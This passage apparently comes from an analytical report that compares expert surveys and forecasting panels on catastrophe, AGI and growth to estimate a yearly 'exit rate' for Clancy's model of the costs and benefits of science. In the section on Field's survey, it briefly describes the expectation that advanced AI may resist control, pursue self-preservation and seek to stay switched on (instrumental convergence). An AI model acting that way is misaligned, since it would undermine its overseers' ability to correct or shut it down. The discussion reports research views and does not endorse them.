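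Without the economic break and Ord's engineered pandemics, the second estimate is still about 1.6% a year, or a 72% chance of a non-biological exit by 2100. The result changes much more if we replace the midpoint of the panel's range with either end. If Clancy's other components stay the same, the chance of an exit by 2100 would be about 50% at one end and 93% at the other.

The two estimates also describe different things. The first is a reconstruction of what the tournament's forecasters believed, which is needed to interpret their pandemic forecasts. The second, 2%, is Clancy's own working assumption about the world. Clancy calls it conservative because it favours the case for pausing science, which the report ends up rejecting.

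### What the exit rate does to the case for science

At 2% a year, the current regime has a half-life of 34 years, meaning it has an even chance of lasting that long. (The average wait for an exit is longer, at 50 years, because some regimes would last for centuries.) At the superforecasters' lowest rate, the half-life is nearly 1,400 years.

The difference matters because the harm and the benefits of science arrive at different times. In Clancy's model, the extra danger from engineered viruses begins in year 15. The benefits begin only in year 74, because a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. A new virus, by contrast, could cross borders within weeks. The table shows the chance that the regime is still in place at each date, which is also the weight the model gives to anything that happens then.

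| Exit rate per year | Half-life | Weight in year 15 | Weight in year 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,390 years | 99% | 96% |
| 0.15% | 460 years | 98% | 90% |
| 0.46% | 150 years | 93% | 71% |
| 0.70% | 99 years | 90% | 60% |
| 2% | 34 years | 74% | 22% |

The first benefits count for almost as much as the first dangers at 0.05%, but less than a third as much at 2%.

Even so, science does more good than harm, as long as engineered pandemics cannot end civilisation. Clancy calculates that a year of science would do as much harm as good if the time of perils raised each person's annual risk of death by 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points, depending on how the model treats health. The tournament forecasts imply far smaller increases, about 0.002 percentage points for superforecasters and 0.04 for experts. A lower exit rate would widen the margin, because more generations would live to enjoy the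 benefits.

Three of the four tournament rates are too low to use in the simpler version of the model, where population grows by 0.6% a year for as long as the regime lasts. If the exit rate is below about 0.6%, population grows faster than the chance of an exit accumulates, and the expected number of future lives is infinite. The more realistic version avoids this because its population levels off at around 13 billion.

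A higher exit rate could more easily overturn the verdict. A rough calculation from Clancy's published results suggests that, if everything else in the model stays the same, science would do more harm than good at an exit rate somewhere between 3% and 4% a year using the experts' estimate of the danger, or around 8% using the superforecasters' much lower estimate. The lower range is not far-fetched, since the most confident judge on the Open Philanthropy panel implied a rate of 2.9% a year from AI alone. Someone who expects AGI soon, treats it as an exit and trusts the biorisk experts could reasonably conclude that today's science will bring its dangers before the world changes and its benefits too late.

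The result is less robust if a pandemic could cause extinction, because each extra year of danger then threatens everything that might follow the current regime. Clancy asks how valuable that future would have to be to justify a pause, measured in years of the present world's total welfare. At an exit rate of 2%, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk justifies a pause only if the future is worth at least 19,000 such years. With the experts' estimate, 95 years is enough in the realistic version of the model and 472 in the simple one. Many people would value humanity's future at more than 472 such years.

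Clancy still favours faster science, giving a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. Even if the experts are right, it may be too late for a pause to delay the danger, or faster science may produce defences that end it sooner. Giving each of these possibilities a 50% chance leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. Clancy notes that the hope of new defences depends on the exit rate, because the current regime has to last long enough for science to produce them.

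The 95-year threshold also depends heavily on the 2% exit rate. Pairing the experts' view of extinction with the 0.46% exit rate from their own side of the tournament makes the benefits of science last much longer and raises the threshold roughly tenfold, to about a thousand years. Someone who values the future beyond the current regime as much as 500 years of present welfare would therefore pause science at the 2% rate but continue it at the 0.46% rate.

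## One-off surveys of specialists

The weakest inputs to Clancy's two estimates are five AI experts' answers about growth and an anonymous panel's range for AGI. Other researchers have surveyed larger groups of specialists about extinction, nuclear war and AI, usually once, without debate or rewards for accuracy. Their results could replace some of Clancy's inputs, but most of the events they asked about only loosely match an exit from the current regime.

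### Extinction, nuclear war and a list of threats

An early survey covered many causes at once. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), gives a median of 19% for the chance that humanity goes extinct before 2100. The medians for each cause were:

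| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
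| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Removing pandemics with Clancy's formula leaves a 17% chance of non-biological extinction, more than three times the 5.1% from the experts in the 2022 tournament. Two features of the survey would push its figures up. Its respondents were attending a conference on catastrophic risk, so they were probably more worried about it than other scholars. Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, though they noted that some blanks might have meant zero.

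The column for a billion deaths is more useful for estimating collapse. A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, close to the tournament's 10% threshold for catastrophe. Participants gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing that many but only a 1% chance of causing extinction, while they gave AI 5% for both. Superforecasters made much the same distinction between the two risks fourteen years later. The concern about nanotechnology looks less justified now. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end humanity, but the tournament's organisers did not ask about them separately.

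The Forecasting Research Institute published a more careful study of nuclear war alone, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

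Ten million deaths would be about a seventh of the toll of the Second World War, and the long-run trends in income and life expectancy continued after that war. A nuclear war that ended the current regime would almost certainly kill more than 10 million people, so the study's answers are upper bounds on the chance of such a war by 2045.

The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, though, where superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both forecasts come to about 0.05% a year, but the death toll in the tournament question was some eighty times higher, so that event should be much rarer. The two groups contained different people, and superforecasters may expect the danger to grow after 2045. People may also be bad at telling apart probabilities this small.

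In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* launched a list of 17 threats, which is more recent than either study. The commission chose the threats by their forecast harm to health, so the list is not a new set of forecasts to 2100. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), each threat is expected to cause at least a billion disability-adjusted life years by 2100, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. If each death accounts for forty such years, a billion equals 25 million deaths over three quarters of a century. Obesity easily qualifies, but the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought them too unlikely to matter this century.

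The commission's list doesn't show how probable each threat is. The commission singled out two threats, nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, as carrying a "non-zero risk of human extinction". The only probabilities Anderson reports from the commission's work are 0.4% and 3% for extinction caused by AI, which superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in the 2022 tournament. Treating the list as independent confirmation of the tournament would therefore count the same forecasts twice.

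The threat of malicious AI also includes AI-designed bioweapons, which would have to count as a biological cause here. In press coverage, McIntyre (2026) put AI first in the headline, *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100*, but wrote in the article that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics top the list.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of roughly 15%. Researchers still use the results as a benchmark. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared AI models' answers with those from the 2023 round.

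AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

The combined forecast gave an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of their doing so in every occupation only by 2116. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

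Respondents were split into the two groups at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. One possible explanation is that the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of practical obstacles to automation, although AI Impacts had told both groups to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption.

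An estimate that stops at 2100 depends heavily on which question is used, because one date falls well inside the century and the other falls outside it. Converting each date into a constant yearly hazard, as Clancy does with the Open Philanthropy panel, gives 2.8% a year and an 89% chance by 2100 for the question about tasks, and 0.7% a year and a 44% chance for the question about occupations. The survey doesn't show which is closer to what AI researchers believe.

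Neither question measures transformation directly, so turning the dates into a chance of an exit also requires estimating how the economy would respond.

AI Impacts separately asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 researchers answered. Half of them gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

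This wording has no deadline, so the same people's median estimate for this century should be no higher than 5%. But when AI Impacts gave another group a version limited to the next hundred years, the median was also 5%. A third group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Wording alone can therefore produce a twofold difference between small probabilities.

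The event also includes permanent disempowerment, which overlaps with transformation because an economy run by AI might also grow explosively. Adding this 5% to a forecast probability of explosive growth would count some futures twice.

### Surveys of attitudes

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to explain the spread of opinion instead of measuring it again. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, so the survey provides no probabilities for an estimate of exit risk.

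About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and hears colleagues say 50% could consistently hold both views. Readers can therefore infer little from a headline about "concerned" experts about the probability those experts have in mind.

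Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge without anyone intending them.

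The people who saw AI as a tool were also less familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining these ideas better might change minds. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also writes in the abstract that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.

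The contrast between professions rests on very few people. On average, safety researchers rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Field reached most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged.

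The safety researchers were more worried than the others, and they were also more likely to believe that existing methods can produce AGI and that it is close enough to worry about. If that holds more widely, the people who give high chances of an AI disaster are largely the people who give high chances of an AI transformation. Their total probabilities of collapse or transformation would then be very high and everyone else's very low, so a median across both groups could be far from almost everyone's forecast.

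Interviews can bring out reasoning that rating scales don't capture. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is relevant to the chance of transformation because AI that speeds up its own development is one of the main reasons people expect explosive growth. The researchers disagreed about whether and when such a feedback loop would take off. The interviewers chose people with varied views, so the 20 out of 25 can't be used to estimate how much of the field agrees.

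In a further survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This policy preference can't be converted into a chance of collapse or transformation. One researcher might want a slowdown because a 2% risk of disaster seems intolerable, while another might accept a 10% risk because of the diseases AI could cure, or because they think a pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

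The choice of question can also make AI researchers seem less worried about existential risk. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry. This is compatible with the 5% median from AI Impacts, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

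### What counts as a catastrophe

MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the highest estimates. It surveyed 272 experts at companies, universities, governments and AI safety institutes using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over 2025–2030, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against them. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10%.

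The MIT study and the 2022 tournament define "catastrophe" differently, so the two sets of results don't show that AI experts had become much more pessimistic. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The MIT study reports nearly that chance within five years for each of 18 separate catastrophes, but an outcome could qualify with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or "civilization-scale intangible harms" such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

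A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, and forecasters afterwards continued to extrapolate from the years before the pandemic. Loss of privacy was one of the 24 risks, and an expert could expect it to become catastrophic without expecting any deaths.

The table sets this definition beside the ones in three other surveys. The shares of humanity use the population at the time.

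| Survey and event | Deaths needed | Share of humanity | Deadline | Median or mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, nuclear wars | 1 billion | 15% | 2100 | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, AI catastrophe, AI experts | 800 million | 10% | 2100 | 12% |
| 2024 nuclear study, experts | 10 million | 0.12% | 2045 | 5% |
| MIT study, each of 18 AI risks | 1 million, or none if other harm is great enough | 0.012% | 2030 | 10% or more |

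The death toll in the last row is about 800 times lower than the tournament's. The MIT figures are also means, not medians. They can't show whether experts expect an exit soon, because nobody asked how much worse than the threshold the outcome would be.

A careless conversion would hide all this. A 10% chance over five years corresponds to a yearly hazard of 2.1%, which compounds to a 79% chance from 2025 to 2100. Clancy's working assumption of 2% a year also implies 79% by 2100, so the study could easily be mistaken for independent support. The match is a coincidence, since the two estimates concern quite different events.

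There is also no defensible way to combine the 18 risks into a single probability. If each had a 10% chance of occurring by 2030, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. The risks overlap heavily, since the list includes both dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons category also covers biological weapons, so even a correct total would mix biological and non-biological risk.

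If governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment. Those two are serious problems but are unlikely to end industrial civilisation by 2030.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), apparently describing the same study, makes a different error by confusing a probability with a share of scientists. It reports a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but its headline states that one in five scientists thought AI "could develop dangerous capabilities". An average estimate of 20% does not show that a fifth of scientists held that view, since all of them might have answered 20%. Field makes a similar mistake when citing AI Impacts, turning what was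 probably a 10% chance by 2026 into an answer given by 10% of experts. The median date Field cites, 2061, is also out of date because it comes from the 2016 round.

### Non-response, consistency and accuracy

Some findings from these surveys hold even if the samples are unrepresentative. In 2023, around 660 published AI researchers told AI Impacts that the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was at least 5%, and a similar number gave a lower figure. These answers show that specialists disagree about the danger and that more than a fringe takes it seriously.

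The proportions are much less certain. If half of the 2,778 respondents would give at least 5%, the share among all 20,000 people contacted could be anywhere between 7% and 93%, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

There is some evidence that researchers' views affect whether they respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions but declined to answer them. Scientific American quotes his objection that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. Worried researchers may also have declined, because they lacked time or their employers discouraged public statements about risk. The UCL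 team complained, in a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2025), that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field. A survey only partly corrects for that if most of the people invited don't respond.

Most of these surveys also cover a single cause, so they can't be used to check whether any respondent's estimates are consistent with each other, and any total built from them would combine answers from different groups, as the experts' 30% in Clancy's first calculation does. The 2008 participants estimated both the separate causes and the total. Their medians for the separate causes sum to about 17%, excluding nuclear wars, which the figure for all wars already includes. That is reasonably close to their 19% total, but it only shows that the group's medians are roughly consistent, not that any one person's estimates are.

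Accuracy is the hardest thing to judge. The UCL researchers say their respondents' views are valuable for what they reveal about current perceptions, not for "their predictive power". The AI Impacts results give some reason for similar caution. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for machines beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The new venues in the 2023 round don't explain the change, since researchers from them held much the same opinions as the rest. ChatGPT came out between the rounds, so researchers probably did change their minds. But AI Impacts recruited its respondents afresh, so comparing the rounds can't show which researchers changed their minds, or whether those who did had been the better forecasters.

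## Repeated expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so it can show changes of mind that the AI Impacts surveys cannot. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to set it up.

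The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 AI policy specialists, and about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About a quarter of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing.

Some experts don't answer every survey. In February 2026, 231 experts took part, about a third fewer than at the start (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). If the people who drop out differ from those who stay, the panel's median can move without anyone changing their mind. The best evidence of a real change in opinion therefore comes from people who answered the same question twice.

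Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts on a large panel accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew which experts to trust.

### Catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the risk of catastrophe, using the tournament's definition, in wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts as 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 for a catastrophe from any cause, and 2% and 5% for one caused by AI.

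The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds forecasts for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
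| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are reasonably consistent. In February, the median expert on the panel put about 24% on slow progress, 50% on moderate progress, and 20% on rapid progress. With those weights, an overall risk of 5% by 2100 implies a risk of 4% to 5% if progress is moderate. The weights are approximate, partly because LEAP originally asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario, not how likely each one was.

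Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause rises from 10% to 15% if AI progress is rapid. Removing AI's share with the formula Clancy used for biological risk leaves 5.3% with no scenario assumed and 5.6% with rapid progress. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts seem to think rapid AI progress would add a new danger without much affecting the others. But some of them wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

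The experts' 10% is too broad to use as an estimate of exits because it includes pandemics, which wave 9 did not separate out. It can still serve as a rough upper limit on non-biological catastrophe, which comes to 0.14% a year over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

The experts' and superforecasters' views can be compared directly on a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, slightly higher than the experts' 62%. That doesn't show that superforecasters now worry as much as experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity, which would mean some 16 million times as many deaths. Experts gave that outcome only a 2% chance by 2050.

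Wave 9 also covered a way the current regime could end without killing anyone. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two more will join them by 2040. That outcome resembles Clancy's example of a world run by authorities whose values we would reject, although two more authoritarian governments would fall well short of it.

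### Why 10% is not a fall from 20%

Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, twice the figure from LEAP. The two groups contain different kinds of people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute drew the tournament's experts from fields relevant to existential risk, whereas LEAP's are AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, many of whom have no particular interest in human extinction.

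The tournament's experts also spent months debating these risks, while LEAP's members answer a survey. The shorter forecast period matters much less, because if the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance from 2022 to 2100 becomes about 19% from 2026 to 2100.

LEAP's 10% is close to the 9% that superforecasters gave in 2022. It may be that the tournament's experts were unusually worried and that a broader group of specialists would also have given about 10% in 2022. Or LEAP's members might have given a higher figure in 2022 and become more optimistic since. The two medians are consistent with both explanations, but asking the same respondents the wave 9 question again would show which way opinion is moving now.

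### AGI and the scale of AI's impact

LEAP has repeated one question about transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of wave 8, from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

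On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a total of 35% for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. They gave a separate 35% to level 8. Superforecasters gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 31.5%. In the first wave, LEAP gave the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the top two levels come close to the usual meaning of transformative AI.

The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, nine months apart. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all these participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level.

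Much of the movement was towards level 8. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who considered it the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Across all the experts, the average chance of level 8 or higher rose from 63% to 70%, but the chance of level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to 35%. The difference between the levels matters because electricity contributed to the steady gains that Clancy extrapolates and did not end the current regime. A second invention of that size might only continue those gains.

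Wave 8 also asked about AGI, which LEAP defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median arrival year, assuming AGI does arrive, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

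Multiplying the experts' dates by the 80% gives the overall chance by each year, from which one can calculate the yearly hazard in each period:

| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of it | Yearly hazard during it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

A constant hazard of about 2.2% a year would also give a cumulative probability of 80% by 2100. Clancy's assumption of a constant rate fits the panel's combined forecast fairly well, though it need not fit any individual panellist's.

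LEAP's dates imply about a 28% chance of AGI by 2043, almost the same as the 27.5% that Clancy took from the Open Philanthropy judges. This lends some support to Clancy's figure as a forecast of AGI, but not to treating AGI as an exit. Doing so is harder to justify under LEAP's definition than under Open Philanthropy's, because LEAP's would include a system that costs five times as much as a worker.

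The two sets of answers from wave 8 are also hard to reconcile. The experts' dates imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, but they gave a 35% chance of an impact comparable to agriculture's by then. The gap could arise partly because the 35% is an average and the AGI forecasts are medians. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it masters every office job. The impact scale has no objective test for reaching level 9, so a participant can choose it without deciding what would have to change. The AGI question has clearer criteria, so the 22% is easier to interpret.

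### Economic growth

Growth is easier to measure, and most experts expect far less upheaval in it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran their separate study of the American economy from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to make them more representative of the economists invited.

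In the rapid scenario, AI again surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, while matching the cost and reliability of people doing them today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, AI experts 16% and superforecasters 13%. The table shows median forecasts for yearly growth in the United States, averaged over 2045–2049. Its last two columns show the chance of growth above 10%, which the researchers calculated by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves.

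| Group | Growth, no scenario | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Above 10%, no scenario | Above 10%, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected slower growth than the average of about 4% in the United States from 1951 to 1973. The economists mostly argued that economies absorb inventions slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and robot factories take years to build. They also expected ageing populations, trade wars and political instability to offset some of the gains.

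Their typical 80% range in the rapid scenario was wide, from 1% to 7%. But no group's median was close to 30%, the figure some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

The question about growth above 10% is the closest successor to the tournament's question about 15%, but the two are not directly comparable. The tournament's question covered world growth in any single year up to 2100, while the new one covers one country's average growth over five years and excludes a boom in the 2060s. The lower threshold makes a yes more likely, but the other differences make it less likely. The AI experts' 1.4% is therefore not evidence that specialists have abandoned the 25% estimate that five AI experts gave in 2022.

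The fitted curves also seem to understate what the AI experts believed. With no scenario assumed, a quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more. Even if everyone else had put it at zero, the combined chance would be at least 2%, after allowing for the few respondents the researchers left out of the curves. The researchers suggest that forecasts may also be low because participants stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

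LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its AI industry and policy experts gave a median forecast of 6% growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and a quarter of them expected at least 11%. A minority of specialists therefore expect something close to an economic exit in that scenario, though most of them do not expect the scenario to happen.

### The estimate with new inputs

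One can update Clancy's calculation by combining the wave 9 forecast of catastrophe with a forecast of transformation. The new surveys don't include a direct forecast of explosive growth by 2100, but multiplying LEAP's 80% chance of AGI by the chance that explosive growth follows gives an estimate.

Estimates of that second step vary widely. Forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters implied a chance below 4%, and those from its five AI experts implied 29%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. That condition is stricter than LEAP's definition of AGI, which excludes most physical work, so 50% is probably too high to combine with LEAP's 80%.

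The table below uses a 10% chance of catastrophe and assumes that catastrophe and transformation are independent. The last row takes the panel's estimate of 35% by 2040, which is about 3% a year, and continues that yearly rate until 2100.

| What counts as transformation | Transformation by 2100 | Exit by 2100 | Exit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth after AGI, at the superforecasters' odds | 3% | 13% | 0.2% |
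| Explosive growth after AGI, at the AI experts' odds | 23% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Explosive growth after AGI, at 50% odds | 40% | 46% | 0.8% |
| AGI itself | 80% | 82% | 2.3% |
| An impact at least as large as agriculture's | 90% | 91% | 3.2% |

The first four rows use the same forecasts of AGI and catastrophe, yet the chance of an exit ranges from 13% to 82%. Removing pandemics from the 10% would lower each total by a few percentage points at most. Catastrophe accounts for most of the exit risk in the first row but adds only one or two points in the last two, because a world that has already been transformed cannot leave the current regime again. Agreement on what counts as transformation would therefore narrow the range far more than greater precision in forecasting disaster.

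The last row is the least reliable. If AI has not matched the importance of agriculture by 2040, its chance of doing so in each later year might be much lower than 3%, because the delay would be evidence of obstacles. Without the extrapolation, the forecast supports only the claim that the chance by 2100 is at least 35%.

The AGI row is close to Clancy's 2% a year because both count AGI as an exit. Most of the economists would not count it as one. They describe a world in which AI can do nearly everything people can, but growth stays within historical experience. On their view, economic trends would still be useful for forecasting after AGI arrives, and the right figure would be near the top of the table.

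This disagreement also appears among economists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues attributed about 80% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 to each economist's own uncertainty, 19% to disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how likely each level was. They caution that economists may have interpreted the same scenario differently, which would inflate the 19%. Even so, better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would not resolve most of the economists' disagreement about growth.

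Growth may also be too narrow a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), reports that some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted whether American GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers LEAP's next survey, includes a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. Such a jump could break one of the trends that Clancy extrapolates even if economic growth stayed at 3.5%.

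## Prediction platforms, forecasting groups and AI forecasters

LEAP's members give forecasts when they receive a survey, whereas anyone can enter a probability on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, at any time and revise it later. Its headline figure, the "community prediction", is the median of everyone's latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In October 2024, one Metaculus question about global catastrophe had a median of 30% and a mean of 36.1%.

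### The Ragnarök questions

That question belongs to the Ragnarök series, which the user Tamay began in October 2018. The main question in the series is Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which requires the decrease to happen within a five-year period. The community prediction was 36% in March 2024 and 35% in late 2025, when 413 people had taken part.

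Other questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* cover the cause of a catastrophe, assuming one occurs. The table shows each answer multiplied by the 35%, beside the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament. The Metaculus answers come from different dates, the latest being June 2026 for AI.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Forecasters | Implied chance by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters |
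|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 25% | 468 | 8.8% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 7.7% | 4% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% | 33 | 7.2% | – |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 | 3.5% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | 3.2% | 1% |

These shares sum to about 87%, leaving about 13% for engineered pathogens and nanotechnology. The four non-biological rows give a 27% chance of a non-biological catastrophe by 2100, higher than the 8.3% Clancy derived from the tournament's superforecasters and the 16.7% from its experts. A quarter of that 27% comes from the question about "other risks", which 33 people answered.

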